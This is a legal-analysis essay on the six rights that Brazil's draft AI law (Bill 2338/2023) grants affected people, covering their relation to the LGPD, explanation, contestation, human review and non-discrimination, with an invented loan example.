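# The rights of people affected by AI in the Brazilian Senate jurists' draft law

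## The commission's draft and the data protection law behind it

Bill 2338/2023 is the main proposal for a general law on artificial intelligence in Brazil. It began as a draft that a commission of 18 jurists delivered to the Federal Senate on 6 December 2022. Senator Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced the draft as a bill in May 2023, and the Senate passed an amended version on 10 December 2024. The draft's second chapter gives six rights to anyone affected by an AI system, such as a loan applicant scored by a bank's model or a pensioner whose benefit is reduced by a public agency's software. Brazil's general data protection law of 2018, the Lei Geral de Proteção de Dados (LGPD), already included some rights of this kind. Much of the chapter extends that law, and part of it reopens an argument that supporters of human review lost in 2019.

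### The commission and its three pillars

Pacheco created the commission on 17 February 2022 to write a single text that could replace the three AI bills then before the Senate (5.051/2019, 21/2020 and 872/2021). Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a justice of the Superior Tribunal de Justiça (STJ), Brazil's highest court for non-constitutional questions of federal law, chaired it. Laura Schertel Mendes, a professor of civil law at the University of Brasília, was rapporteur, the member who coordinates the drafting and presents the result. Several members came from data protection, including Danilo Doneda, who had worked on the LGPD. He led one of the drafting subgroups and died between the final vote and the delivery of the draft.

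According to Senado Federal's *Relatório Final* (2022), the commission heard more than 50 speakers over four days in April and May 2022, then held an international seminar in June. One of the twelve hearing panels dealt with explanation, human intervention and the correction of bias. The commission also received 102 written submissions, according to Cueva in Senado Federal's *Ata da 11ª Reunião da Comissão de Juristas* (2022). Five subgroups drafted the chapters, and one of them worked on both rights and governance rules.

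The members approved the report on 1 December 2022, in a meeting that lasted 49 minutes. Mendes told them that the text was unanimous. That counts in the draft's favour, but the transcripts of the last two meetings don't show which of the six rights any member had tried to strengthen or weaken. Cueva remarked five days after the approval that members had voiced their opinions intensely in the internal meetings and very little in the public ones.

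In Senado Federal's *Reunião 01/12/2022* (2022), the transcript of the approval meeting, Mendes described the draft's three pillars: a list of rights for affected people, a grading of systems by risk, and governance duties for the companies that supply or operate them. In the draft, a supplier develops an AI system for the market or for its own service, and an operator uses one professionally. The draft grades systems by purpose. Article 14 bans a few uses, such as universal social scoring by the state, and Article 17 lists fourteen high-risk purposes, including credit rating, hiring and health care. Most of the heavier governance duties, such as automatic logging, reliability tests and an algorithmic impact assessment, apply only to high-risk systems.

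Mendes said that the rights apply to anyone a system affects, whatever the system's risk level. For example, if a social network's moderation software suspended an account, the user could ask for an explanation, even though the network would ordinarily owe no impact assessment because content moderation is not among the Article 17 purposes.

Her statement needs qualifying, because the commission separated basic rights from stronger ones in the explanatory statement that opens the report of the Senado Federal. Basic rights apply wherever people and machines interact. Stronger rights, such as contestation and human intervention, apply only if the system produces relevant legal effects or has a significant impact on the person. This threshold is separate from the risk categories. The supplier classifies the system by its purpose before release, whereas the right to contestation depends on how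 an output affected a particular individual. A system classified as low-risk can therefore still affect someone enough to give them every right in the chapter.

### What the LGPD already gave

The LGPD governs the processing of personal data, meaning information about an identified or identifiable person. It gives that person, called the data subject, rights mainly against the controller, the company or public body that decides how to process the data. The national data protection authority, the Agência Nacional de Proteção de Dados (ANPD), enforces the law.

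Article 6 sets out ten principles, which bind controllers even if nobody complains. In the consolidated text, Câmara dos Deputados' *Lei nº 13.709, de 14 de agosto de 2018* (2018), three of them come close to the subject matter of the AI draft:

- Data quality guarantees data subjects accurate, clear, relevant and up-to-date data.
- Transparency guarantees clear information about the processing, subject to trade and industrial secrets.
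- Non-discrimination forbids processing for unlawful or abusive discriminatory purposes.

Because the last of these uses the word "purposes", a lender whose model unintentionally disadvantages Black applicants can argue that it had no discriminatory purpose. The AI draft rules out that argument by defining discrimination by either its purpose or its effect.

Article 18 lists the rights that data subjects exercise by request. These include confirmation that a controller holds their data, access to the data, correction, portability to another provider and withdrawal of consent. Data subjects can also demand that the controller anonymise, block or delete data that are unnecessary, excessive or unlawfully processed, and can petition the ANPD against a controller.

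The AI chapter derives directly from Article 20 of the data protection law. Article 20 lets a data subject request review of decisions that a controller makes solely through automated processing and that affect the person's interests, including decisions that build a personal, professional, consumer or credit profile. On request, the controller must also provide clear and adequate information about the criteria and procedures behind the decision, subject to trade and industrial secrecy. If the controller withholds information on those grounds, the ANPD may audit the processing for discriminatory aspects.

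The audit is a weak substitute for the information because it covers only discrimination and the ANPD can choose whether to carry it out. If someone has a bad credit score because of a debt they paid off years ago, the problem is a data error, which an audit for discrimination might not find.

### How the human reviewer disappeared

Article 20 of the LGPD originally gave data subjects the stronger right to request review by a natural person, meaning a human being. The president signed the law on 14 August 2018, and the official gazette, the Diário Oficial da União, published it the next day as *Lei No 13.709, de 14 de agosto de 2018* (2018).

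The requirement for human review stayed in the law's text for four months. On 27 December 2018, President Michel Temer issued Provisional Measure 869, a decree that has the force of law at once but lapses unless Congress converts it into a statute. Among other changes, it removed the words "by a natural person" from Article 20. When Congress converted the measure in 2019, it kept the shortened main clause but added a paragraph that again required a human to carry out the review. President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed that paragraph when he signed the rest as Law 13.853 on 8 July 2019.

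The main clause in Câmara dos Deputados' *Lei 13.853, de 8 de julho de 2019* (2019) gives a right to request review but does not specify who must carry it out. Under that wording, a company could answer a request by running the file through a second program. The LGPD came into force only in September 2020, so nobody ever had a chance to use the original guarantee.

In a journal article on whether a human must do the review, Sardinha wrote that unfair and discriminatory decisions may continue without this requirement, but that imposing it is something of a disincentive for digital businesses. Both effects are plausible, though the cost to business depends heavily on how many people ask for review, which no one could have known when the issue was argued in 2019.

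Figures on litigation now exist. Silva, Costa and colleagues (2026), in *Relatório Painel LGPD nos Tribunais*, studied 5,555 Brazilian court decisions from October 2024 to October 2025 that discussed the LGPD in some depth and cited at least one of its provisions. Of these, 613 named a specific right of data subjects. Review of automated decisions was the right that courts cited most:

| Right | Decisions citing it |
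|---|---|
| Review of automated decisions (Article 20) | 230 |
| Correction of data (Article 18) | 144 |
| Anonymisation, blocking or deletion (Article 18) | 127 |
| Access to data (Article 18) | 121 |
| Information about processing (Article 9) | 109 |

Some caution is warranted because AI tools selected and classified the decisions, with an average accuracy of about 94% on a sample that humans checked, and because Mendes co-directs the research centre behind the project. Judges may also cite a right without deciding the case on it. Silva and colleagues found that judges in the credit-score disputes often mentioned Article 20 but decided the cases on the rights to access, correction or deletion.

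Article 20 mattered mostly in disputes over blocked accounts, involving drivers and couriers whom an app had removed or users whom a social network had suspended. The STJ ruled in June 2024 that a ride-hailing platform must tell a driver, on request, the criteria behind an automated removal, and that the driver must have a chance to seek review afterwards. Lower courts have since disagreed with one another. Some have held that blocking a worker automatically, with no defence and no human review, is unlawful, and have ordered the platform to pay damages and reactivate the account. These courts are already requiring the human reviewer that the veto removed. Others have rejected claims because the worker could not prove having first asked the platform for a review.

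### Six rights, and a wider circle of people

Article 5 of the draft gives affected people the following rights:

1. prior information about their interactions with AI systems;
2. an explanation of a system's decision, recommendation or prediction;
3. contestation of decisions or predictions that produce legal effects or significantly affect their interests;
4. human determination and participation in decisions, in light of the context and the state of the art;
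5. non-discrimination and the correction of direct, indirect, unlawful or abusive discriminatory bias;
6. privacy and the protection of personal data, under the relevant legislation.

Pacheco (2023), in *Projeto de Lei N° 2338, de 2023*, kept the list with only trivial changes of wording.

This list differs from the LGPD in two ways. The first is who holds the rights. The LGPD gives rights only to data subjects, the people whose data is being processed, while the draft gives them to anyone affected by an AI system. For example, dispatch software might send the only free ambulance to another district while a patient who does not appear in the system's data is left waiting. The LGPD would give that patient no rights, but the draft would treat the patient as an affected person and the dispatch system as high-risk.

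The draft and the LGPD differ even more on policing. Article 4 of the LGPD excludes data processing done solely for public security or criminal investigation and leaves it to a separate law. The draft has no such exclusion. It lists tools that estimate a person's likelihood of offending as high-risk, and the people they rate would have the same rights under the chapter as anyone else.

Article 4 defines suppliers, operators and two kinds of discrimination, but the draft never defines "affected", even though it has a chapter on the rights of affected people. The term might cover the relatives of a patient whom a diagnostic system misdiagnoses, or the employees of a firm denied credit by a model. Even the firm itself is not clearly excluded. The explanatory statement describes the vulnerable party as a natural person, but the articles say only "person". Courts or the future authority would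 have to decide who counts.

The second change extends coverage beyond fully automated decisions. Article 20 of the LGPD covers decisions taken solely by automated means, so a bank can try to avoid it by having an employee click "confirm" on every score. The draft covers decisions, recommendations and predictions, and the commission wrote in its explanatory statement that it wanted due process for people facing wholly or partly automated decisions. Under that approach the employee's click changes little, since the score is already a prediction. This is probably the most useful extension in the chapter, because so many consequential systems advise an official or manager who makes the formal decision.

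The draft is narrower than the LGPD in one respect. Article 20 of the LGPD applies to automated processing of any kind, even a spreadsheet formula, while the draft applies only to AI systems. It defines these as systems that infer how to reach given objectives using machine learning or approaches based on logic and knowledge representation. A fixed rule that rejects every applicant under 21 might fall outside that definition. Rejected applicants could still rely on the LGPD, because Article 44 of the draft preserves rights that exist elsewhere in Brazilian law.

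### Why privacy has no section of its own

The chapter has separate sections on information and explanation, on contestation and human intervention, and on discrimination, but none on privacy. Article 5(VI) grants the right to privacy "under the relevant legislation", which in practice means mostly the LGPD.

The commission gave no reason for this in its explanatory statement, but a likely one is that a second set of privacy rules, worded slightly differently, would have led to disputes over which set governed a given case. Where the draft goes into detail, it repeats the LGPD almost word for word. Article 9(1) guarantees correction of incomplete, inaccurate or outdated data that AI systems use. It also lets people request the anonymisation, blocking or deletion of data that are unnecessary, excessive or unlawfully processed, and cites Article 18 of the LGPD as the basis.

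Article 9(1) adds little beyond its placement within the right to contest a decision, which lets someone disputing a refused loan challenge the refusal and the outdated debt record together. It does not specify whether "data used by AI systems" includes the data a developer used to train a model, or only the data an operator enters about the person. If it does include training data, deleting a record after training would not by itself change the model.

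The cross-reference also limits the draft's protections, because a right that depends on the LGPD has the same gaps as the LGPD. Someone rated by a police risk tool gains a right to an explanation under the draft, but for privacy Article 5(VI) relies on the LGPD, which excludes policing.

### Enforcement

Suppliers and operators must tell people, clearly and accessibly, how to exercise the six rights. If that fails, Article 6 allows individual and collective claims before the administrative authorities and the courts. Collective claims matter for AI in particular because one rejected job applicant can rarely show that a screening model disadvantages women, whereas an association suing for thousands of applicants can compare their outcomes.

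Under Article 32, the executive branch would designate the authority that supervises the law. Affected people could petition that authority against an operator, but only after proving that they had complained and that the operator had not resolved the complaint within a period set by regulation. The provision mentions only operators, not suppliers, so a person harmed by a flaw in a purchased system would have to petition against the company that used it. Article 6 neither sets nor rules out a similar precondition for going to court. Judges already disagree about whether an app driver must ask the platform for review before suing, and the same disagreement could easily arise under the draft.

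Article 27 requires suppliers and operators to compensate in full for the damage they cause, but the basis for their liability depends on the system's risk category. For high-risk systems, they are liable without fault, in proportion to their part in the damage. For other systems, the law presumes they are at fault unless they prove otherwise. The user of the suspended social media account would therefore have a somewhat harder damages claim than a rejected borrower, though both would have the same right to an explanation.

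The authority could also impose penalties under Article 36, ranging from a warning to a permanent suspension of the system or a ban on processing particular databases. Fines may reach R$50 million per infraction. For private companies, they are also capped at 2% of the revenue of the company, group or conglomerate in Brazil in its last financial year, excluding taxes. The LGPD has the same two caps. A company with R$100 million in Brazilian revenue therefore risks a fine of at most R$2 million per infraction. The maximum fine stops growing once revenue reaches R$2.5 billion, so for the largest technology companies an order to suspend the system is likely to be the more serious threat.

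## The rights to prior information and to an explanation

Article 7 of the draft sets out what people must be told before they interact with an AI system, and Article 8 lets them ask for an explanation of an output that affects them. People who don't know that an AI system was used to assess them are unlikely to ask for an explanation, so any gap in Article 7 also weakens Article 8.

### Information before the event

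Under Article 7, affected people have a right to clear and adequate information before "contracting for or using" a system. The information must cover:

- the automated nature of the interaction and the decision;
- a general description of the system, the kinds of output it is meant to produce and the consequences for the person;
- the identity of the operators and the governance measures they adopted;
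- the roles of the system and of any humans in the decision;
- the categories of personal data that the system uses;
- measures for security, non-discrimination and reliability, including accuracy, precision and coverage.

The supervising authority could add to the list by regulation. *Análise preliminar pela Autoridade Nacional de Proteção de Dados (ANPD)* (Machado, Anjos and colleagues, 2023) sets out the data protection authority's position on the bill and compares this right with Article 9 of the LGPD. Article 9 entitles data subjects to learn such things as the purpose, form and duration of the processing. The draft adds facts about the system itself. A loan applicant could learn how accurate a bank's model is overall, but not necessarily for people like them, because Article 7 doesn't require figures by group. A model that is right 95% of the time can still be much less accurate for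 a small minority of applicants.

Companies must also use easily recognisable icons or symbols, where applicable, to show that an interaction or decision is automated. One written submission to the commission proposed a standard icon for all AI products. The draft doesn't require one, so each company could create its own unless the authority set a common design.

The draft also requires that people exposed to emotion recognition or biometric categorisation receive information about the system's use and functioning in the place where the exposure occurs. A shop whose cameras guessed customers' moods, or sorted customers by apparent age, would have to notify them but would not have to let them opt out. The draft does not define either kind of system.

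The other paragraph concerns systems intended for vulnerable groups, such as children, older people and people with disabilities. Developers must design these systems so that members of those groups can understand how the systems work and what their own rights are. Because the duty applies only to systems intended for such groups, it may not cover a general chatbot that many children use, though it would cover a reading app for eight-year-olds.

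### The job applicant who never uses the system

Suppose a retailer runs every CV through a screening model, which rejects some applicants before a recruiter opens their files. The applicants neither contract for the model nor use it. Article 7 requires that people be informed before contracting or use, but doesn't specify whose. If it means the applicants', the duty to inform never arises, but if it means the retailer's, the retailer must tell applicants before it runs the model.

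The wider reading has more support in the text. Article 4 defines an operator as someone who "employs or uses" an AI system, so in the draft's vocabulary the retailer is a user. Article 7 also gives the right to affected people and refers to decisions in processes that affect them. But Article 5 describes the right as information about people's "interactions" with AI systems, and it is hard to say that a rejected applicant interacted with software they had never heard of.

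Hiring is a high-risk purpose, so applicants have a partial fallback in Article 20(V). It obliges suppliers and operators of high-risk systems to make general information about the model's logic and criteria available to people it might affect. But a retailer could do that on a web page that no applicant would think to look for. The final report of the Senado Federal records a seminar speaker's similar point that people judged by AI first have to discover that it happened. Adding words such as "or before an operator uses the system to assess them" to Article 7 would make it clear that applicants must be informed beforehand.

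### Who counts as affected

The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL), a think tank within the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, raised the same problem from the companies' side. The firm and more than 85 member companies fund CIPL, and large companies would have to supply most of these notices and explanations. CIPL states that its comments don't represent the views of any individual member. It supported much of the bill, including its grading of systems by risk.

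CIPL objected that the draft does not define "people affected by AI systems" and that the term would probably cover everyone, even people with no connection to Brazil. It also asked what prior information companies must give, and whether "interaction" includes cases where a system processes someone's data without their active participation. It warned that too much information would lead to "notice fatigue", in which people stop reading.

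The commission had finished its work before CIPL wrote, so its members' reply has to be drawn from what they said elsewhere. Their explanatory statement counts information among the basic rights and gives examples of people AI already affects every day, such as by targeting advertising at them or assessing their eligibility for credit or public programmes. Few of these people actively use the system, which suggests that the commission chose the breadth deliberately.

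Mendes was less clear on this point. In Senado Federal's *5ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2023), the transcript of an October hearing, she said that people need to know when they are interacting with an AI system and not a human being, which describes a chatbot better than a CV filter.

So CIPL is right about the drafting, but its own suggestion wouldn't narrow the term much. It recommended that Brazil consider the categories of the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law, which define an affected person as anyone else affected by a system's operation, "including by interacting with the system". Interaction is only one example, so the rejected job applicant would qualify.

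### What an explanation must contain

The answer to a request under Article 8 must cover the criteria and procedures, the main factors behind the specific output, and five listed items covered in the loan example below. It must be free and in language that lets the person understand the result. It is due within 15 days of the request, with one 15-day extension allowed if the case is complex. The article doesn't specify who has to answer. A bank that bought its scoring model from another company might not know enough to explain it, and each company could refer the customer to the other.

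The right to an explanation in Article 8 has no threshold of legal effects or significant impact, unlike the rights to contestation and human review. A viewer could ask a streaming service why it recommended a film, and the service would have to give a free answer covering all five items. CIPL argued that the right should apply only to higher-risk uses, because explanations of every application would mean little to users.

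People often can't tell whether an output matters until they have the explanation, so a threshold is harder to justify than the film example suggests. If a courier receives fewer orders one week, an algorithm may have downgraded them, or it may just have been a quiet week. With a threshold, the platform could refuse to explain by claiming that the effect was minor, and the courier would have no information to dispute this. A better compromise would keep the right for everyone and vary the amount of detail with the stakes.

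### A refused loan

This example is invented. A bank refuses Marina a loan because its system gave her a score of 540 and the cut-off is 600. The system is a simple scorecard that awards up to 1,000 points across four criteria. Marina asks for an explanation, and an adequate answer would contain the following:

| Item of Article 8 | What the bank tells Marina |
|---|---|
| I. The system's logic, and the meaning and expected consequences of the decision | The score estimates how likely she is to repay. The bank refuses applicants below 600. She scored 540, so it will not lend to her now, but she may apply again. |
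| II. The system's share in the decision | The score alone decided the outcome. No employee assessed the application. |
| III. The data and their source, the criteria and, where appropriate, their weighting, applied to her case | Payment history: 150 of 300 points, because a credit bureau reported an unpaid debt of R$2,400. Income, from her payslips: 180 of 250. Existing loans, from the bank's records: 120 of 250. Time in her current job, from the application form: 90 of 200. |
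| IV. How to contest the decision | Through a form in the bank's app or at any branch, with any evidence that the data are wrong. |
| V. The possibility of human intervention | She may ask for a credit analyst to review the refusal. |

The answer should also name the debt as the main factor. Suppose Marina paid it off two years ago and a correct record would add 80 points to her score. She would then score 620 and get the loan. The third item gives her the information she needs to spot the mistake. Article 8 doesn't require the bank to tell her what would have changed the result, although that is probably what most refused borrowers want to know.

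Under Article 20 of the LGPD alone, Marina would be entitled to clear and adequate information about the bank's criteria and procedures. The bank could reply that it automatically scores applicants on payment history, income, existing loans and length of employment, and refuses those below a cut-off. It could try to withhold the cut-off and the points as trade secrets. Marina would not learn about the R$2,400 debt from this reply and would have to find it through a separate request for access to her data. A court might interpret "adequate" as requiring more detail, but only if Marina sued.

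Machado and colleagues saw marked convergence between the two provisions and concluded that the ANPD should have a relevant role in regulating explanations. That would make sense for Marina, who would otherwise have two overlapping rights that two authorities might interpret differently.

### Trade secrets

Unlike Article 20 of the LGPD, Article 8 of the draft does not mention trade secrets. Pacheco's bill protects them only in its provisions on governance duties for high-risk systems (Article 20(V)), the published conclusions of impact assessments (Article 26), and the public database of high-risk systems (Article 43).

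Article 20(V) requires suppliers and operators of high-risk systems to give people, on request, adequate information for interpreting a specific result, subject to trade secrecy. Credit rating is a high-risk purpose, so Marina could ask for much the same information under either article, but only Article 20(V) has the secrecy exception.

Marina's lawyer would argue that the drafters wrote the trade secrecy exception into three other articles, so they must have left it out of Article 8 on purpose. The bank's lawyer would reply that trade secrecy is among the existing rights that Article 44 preserves. Marina has the better argument on the text, but it is weakest on the weighting of the criteria, which the bank would most want to withhold. Item III requires the weighting only "when appropriate", so the bank could disclose the debt but withhold the points.

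The commission knew about the dispute. Febraban, the Brazilian banking federation, told it that transparency rules must fully respect business secrecy, and the industry confederation CNI asked for an exception like the LGPD's. The consumer organisation Idec wanted a rule to stop companies from using trade secrecy to block transparency. The commission did not explain its choice of wording in its explanatory statement.

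The conflict may be narrower than these positions suggest. Alexandre Pacheco da Silva told a commission hearing that companies put up little resistance to disclosing input data, and that secrecy becomes an obstacle when people ask how a system decides. Renato Leite Monteiro told the commission that a right to explanation should not be confused with publishing source code. A court could protect the bank's code and formula and still order the bank to tell Marina which facts about her led to the refusal.

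The case for secrecy is stronger in fraud detection. Ana Paula Bialer warned the commission that detailed explanations could help people get around systems that protect users. If a bank told a fraudster which pattern of transfers triggered an alert, the fraudster could avoid that pattern next time. Article 8 has no exception for fraud detection either.

### Whether the explanation can be true

Marina's explanation is accurate because her bank uses a scorecard. The points add up to the score, and the score determines whether she gets the loan, so listing the points gives the actual reasons. Many machine-learning models combine their inputs in ways that people cannot read directly, so lenders that use them need a separate method to produce an explanation.

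*The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) tested several kinds of explanation on legal experts, using a hypothetical case in which a bank's automated system decided on credit. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. The study could not conclude that any one method complied with the European Union's data protection regulation. It was small, with nine valid questionnaires and six interviews, and Brazilian law differs. Still, ordinary borrowers are unlikely to understand these explanations better than specialists in AI and law do, and Article 8 requires language that borrowers can understand.

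An explanation can be easy to understand but wrong. State and colleagues asked experts what they thought of the explanations, which doesn't test whether the explanations matched the models' inner workings. The methods they used calculate an explanation from a model's inputs and outputs. One of them, SHAP, assigns each input a positive or negative contribution to the result. Contrastive explanations instead show a similar case with a different outcome.

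A variation on Marina's case shows how SHAP can mislead. Suppose the model deducts 80 points only if an applicant has both an unpaid debt and less than a year in their job. Marina has both, so her score drops from 620 to 540. SHAP is based on Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages the effect of adding each factor over every possible order. If the debt is added first, it changes nothing, and adding the short employment then lowers the score by 80 points. If the employment is added first, the debt lowers the score by 80. Compared with an applicant who has neither problem, each factor therefore has an average contribution of −40 points.

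Clearing the debt would raise Marina's score to 620. The calculation is correct, but she could easily conclude from it that her score would rise only to 580, still below the cut-off. A contrastive explanation would show her the effect of clearing the debt, but it might leave out that a longer time in her job would have had the same effect.

Current methods can usually identify inputs that mattered to a specific output, but for a complex model they can't guarantee a faithful account of how the model reached the result. Asking the system doesn't guarantee one either. A recruiter who asks a language model why it rejected a CV receives more generated text, which may not match whatever produced the rejection.

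Witnesses disagreed in 2022 about what the law should do when a company cannot explain its system's decisions. Luca Belli told the commission that a developer whose algorithm had 50,000 variables might be unable to comply with a duty to explain. Paulo Rená took the stricter view that companies should not offer the public a tool whose discrimination they cannot explain. The draft is closer to Rená's view, since Article 8 makes no exception for cases where an explanation is impossible, whereas Article 10 allows alternatives to human review where review is demonstrably impossible.

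Much would depend on how courts read "main factors". If a list of SHAP contributions is enough, most companies could comply, but some of their customers would be misled as Marina was. If the factors must be the ones that actually determined the decision, lenders would have a strong reason to go back to scorecards. Reverting to simpler models may be acceptable in lending, but it would be harder to accept in medicine. Bruno Jorge Soares gave the commission the example of a radiologist whose software compares a scan with a large bank of images, and argued that demanding a complete explanation would sacrifice the benefit of using the software.

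## The rights to contest a decision, to human review and to non-discrimination

Articles 9 to 11 of the draft let people act on an explanation by challenging the outcome and, in serious cases, having a human decide. Article 12 bans discriminatory systems whether or not anyone complains.

### Which outcomes people can contest

Article 9 gives affected people the right to contest, and request review of, decisions, recommendations or predictions that produce relevant legal effects or significantly affect their interests. The draft defines neither phrase. A refused loan or a reduced pension would clearly qualify, and a film recommendation wouldn't. A harder case is a small trader whose posts a social network shows to fewer people each month. No single ranking decision does much harm, but together they could close the business, and it is unclear from the text whether small effects can be counted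 together.

This threshold is higher than the one in Article 20 of the LGPD, which requires only that a decision affect the person's interests. However, Article 9 also covers partly automated decisions, whereas the European Union's data protection regulation gives a right to contest only fully automated ones. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) notes that the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that "decision" has a broad meaning in credit scoring. Brazilian courts wouldn't need such a ruling, because Article 9 names predictions.

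Article 9 also sets no deadline for reconsidering a decision. A company would have 15 days to explain a refusal but could take months to reconsider it, unless the supervising authority set a deadline under its Article 32 power to regulate the procedure.

### Contestable inferences

Article 9(2) extends the right to outputs based on discriminatory or unreasonable inferences, or on inferences that breach objective good faith, the Brazilian civil-law standard of fair dealing. It defines these as inferences that:

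- use data that are unsuitable or abusive for the purpose;
- rely on imprecise or statistically unreliable methods; or
- do not adequately consider people's individuality and personal characteristics.

Under the paragraph, the right to contest "also" covers these inferences, so the list doesn't limit the grounds for a challenge. A borrower could still contest a refusal over a simple data error. Accurate data can also be unsuitable, so a lender that scored applicants on their pharmacy purchases would be open to challenge.

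It is harder to prove that a method is unreliable, and an explanation under Article 8 may not be enough. For example, an applicant might learn from the explanation that asking for a larger loan would have raised their chance of approval. Freiesleben and colleagues showed that such a conflict with common sense proves only that the model is wrong somewhere among similar cases, so this applicant's refusal may still be correct.

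One proposal for stronger evidence relies on predictive multiplicity, which occurs when equally accurate models give different results for the same person. This can happen because developers make arbitrary choices when they train a model, such as the random numbers that start the process. Suppose a bank trains 100 such models, of which 60 refuse an applicant and 40 accept her. Whichever result her data support, at least 40 of the models are wrong. If the bank picked its model arbitrarily from the set, it therefore ran at least a 40% risk of misjudging her. The argument is sound if the bank's data about her are correct, but only the bank can easily run the test, and nothing in the draft law clearly requires it to.

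### Whether any prediction can respect individuality

No statistical prediction would satisfy a literal reading of the requirement to consider individuality. A model gives the same output to everyone with the same inputs. Marina, the invented borrower who scored 540 against a cut-off of 600, got that score because of how earlier borrowers with similar records behaved. Adding more inputs makes the comparison group smaller, but the bank still judges her by what other people did.

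The draft can't mean that, since it lists credit rating and hiring as high-risk purposes and allows both. The word "adequately" allows a milder reading, in which the model must use enough relevant information about the person. A detailed scorecard would meet that requirement, but a score based on a postcode alone would not. Courts would struggle to decide how much information is enough, and companies would have a reason to collect more personal data, even though Article 19 requires them to adopt techniques that minimise its use.

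A better reading is that the operator must consider relevant facts that were not among the model's inputs. Freiesleben and colleagues call such facts "overruling evidence". In a loan decision, let X be the model's inputs, E the extra facts and τ the probability of repayment that the bank requires. The bank should lend if P(repay | X, E) > τ, even if P(repay | X) is below τ.

For example, suppose the unpaid debt on Marina's record is genuine. Borrowers with her score repay 70% of the time, and the bank requires 80%. But she has just signed a contract for a job at twice her salary, and the scorecard has no field for future income. If 85% of borrowers with her score and a contract like hers repay, then by its own standard the bank should lend to her.

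Any prediction can meet this test as long as someone looks at the extra evidence. But the bank has no statistics on borrowers with such contracts, so in practice the 85% would be a credit analyst's guess. Freiesleben and colleagues proved that extra evidence can't increase the expected number of wrong decisions, but their proof assumes that the decision-maker uses the evidence perfectly. An analyst who gives too much weight to a persuasive story might do worse than the scorecard.

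### When a human must decide

Article 9 doesn't specify who carries out the review, which is the gap that the 2019 veto left in the LGPD. Other provisions bring in a human:

| Provision | When it applies | What the person gets |
|---|---|---|
| Article 10 | Relevant legal effects or significant impact | Human intervention or review, on request |
| Article 10, exception | Human review is provably impossible | Effective alternative measures that ensure a fresh analysis, taking the person's arguments into account, and repair of any damage |
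| Article 11 | Impact that is irreversible or hard to reverse, or decisions that may endanger life or physical integrity | Meaningful human involvement and a final human decision, without having to ask |
| Article 21(IV) | A public body uses a high-risk system, with the same effects as in Article 10 | Human explanation and review by the competent public official |

Operators would have to prove that human review is impossible, and high cost alone shouldn't be enough. Article 10 requires review only when somebody asks, so a social network that removes a million posts a day wouldn't need people to check them all. Review might really be impossible if a system had deleted the images it compared, leaving a reviewer nothing to examine. Operators who kept poor records would then benefit from the exception, since the duty to keep automatic logs covers only high-risk systems. The exception might also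 let an operator use a second program for the fresh analysis, now that language models can read and answer a written complaint.

Article 10 includes a duty to consider the person's arguments only in its exception, so it doesn't expressly require a human reviewer to read Marina's employment contract. However, the draft's general principles include due process and the right to be heard.

Article 11 requires a person to make the final decision where an AI system may endanger people's physical integrity, with no exception for cases where this is impossible. The rule suits a decision to withdraw a patient's treatment, but it fits badly with self-driving cars because nobody can approve each use of the brakes. Yet Article 17 implies that companies may operate autonomous vehicles, since it lists them as high-risk where they may endanger people's physical integrity. Article 11 needs an exception for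 systems that must act faster than a person can.

Mendes explained at the approval meeting that the commission had debated a whole chapter on public bodies but settled for a single article with extra duties (transcript in Senado Federal, *Notas Taquigráficas*, 2022). Article 21(IV) provides for review for the "citizen", whereas Article 10 refers to the "person". A foreigner flagged by a border-control system may therefore have to rely on Article 10, which has an exception for cases where review is impossible.

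For someone like Marina, Article 10 restores the right to human review that was removed from the LGPD in 2019. For others it restores the right only partly, because the original had no significance threshold, no exception for cases where human review is impossible, and no limitation to AI. In a technical note for Direitos na Rede, a coalition of Brazilian digital rights organisations, Azevedo, Buarque and Pereira (2023) asked for the word "review" to be added to Article 5(IV), which provides only for human "determination" and "participation". This would be tidier but would change little, since Article 10 already contains the word.

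A separate consumer bill also includes human review of automated decisions. The science and technology committee of the Chamber of Deputies, Brazil's lower house, approved it in June 2026, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026).

### Whether reviewers correct errors

Human review helps only if reviewers overturn wrong outcomes. They may instead defer to the system, a tendency known as automation bias. Deferring is also safer for employees, because a credit analyst who overrules the score gets the blame if the borrower defaults.

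Article 20 requires that the people who supervise high-risk systems be able to understand a system's limits, know about the tendency to over-rely on its output, and override or reverse a result. The draft doesn't extend these requirements to people who review decisions made by other systems, such as a moderator who reconsiders the suspension of a social media account.

In Brazilian policing, officers decide whether to act on a facial recognition alert, and recent cases are discouraging. Transparência Brasil's *Position on PL 2338/2020 and biometric identification systems (facial recognition)* describes an 80-year-old man whom police held for ten hours in April 2025 after São Paulo's Smart Sampa cameras misidentified him as a wanted rapist. In Sergipe state, a system misidentified the same woman twice at one event in 2024, and one of the resulting stops was so rough that she urinated in fear.

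These cases show that officers sometimes act on false alerts, but not how often. An officer who checks an alert, realizes it flagged the wrong person and takes no action is unlikely to make the news. Policing may also be a poor guide to lending, where a reviewer has more time. A better measure would be the share of wrong outcomes that reviewers catch, which requires someone to check a sample independently. The share of reviewed decisions they overturn is easier to count, but a low figure could mean an accurate system or reviewers who approve decisions without checking them. Articles 10 and 21 don't require operators to publish either figure.

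Reviewers are more likely to be useful if they have information the system lacked. An analyst who sees only Marina's file and her score has little reason to disagree with the score, but her new contract would provide one.

### What counts as discrimination

Article 12 gives people affected by AI outputs a right to fair and equal treatment. It bans systems that "may" lead to direct, indirect, unlawful or abusive discrimination, so a claimant wouldn't have to wait for harm to occur.

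Pacheco's bill defines discrimination as any distinction, exclusion, restriction or preference, in public or private life, whose purpose or effect is to deny or restrict people's equal enjoyment of their rights because of personal characteristics. These characteristics include race, gender, age, disability, socioeconomic class and geographic origin. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule, practice or criterion can disadvantage members of a specific group, unless it has a reasonable and legitimate aim or justification.

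The commission took these definitions from the Inter-American Convention against Racism, which Brazil promulgated in 2022 with the status of a constitutional amendment. In its explanatory statement, published by the Senado Federal, the commission described racism as central among the structural inequalities of Brazilian society and wrote that the law should not simply copy foreign rules. Because the convention has constitutional status, legislators couldn't remove its protection through an ordinary law, even if they weakened Article 12.

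Article 12 allows different treatment that has demonstrated, reasonable and legitimate aims or justifications. For instance, a medical model may use a patient's sex to estimate the risk of breast cancer. The word "demonstrated" suggests that the operator must produce evidence for the justification.

### A hiring filter that scores postcodes

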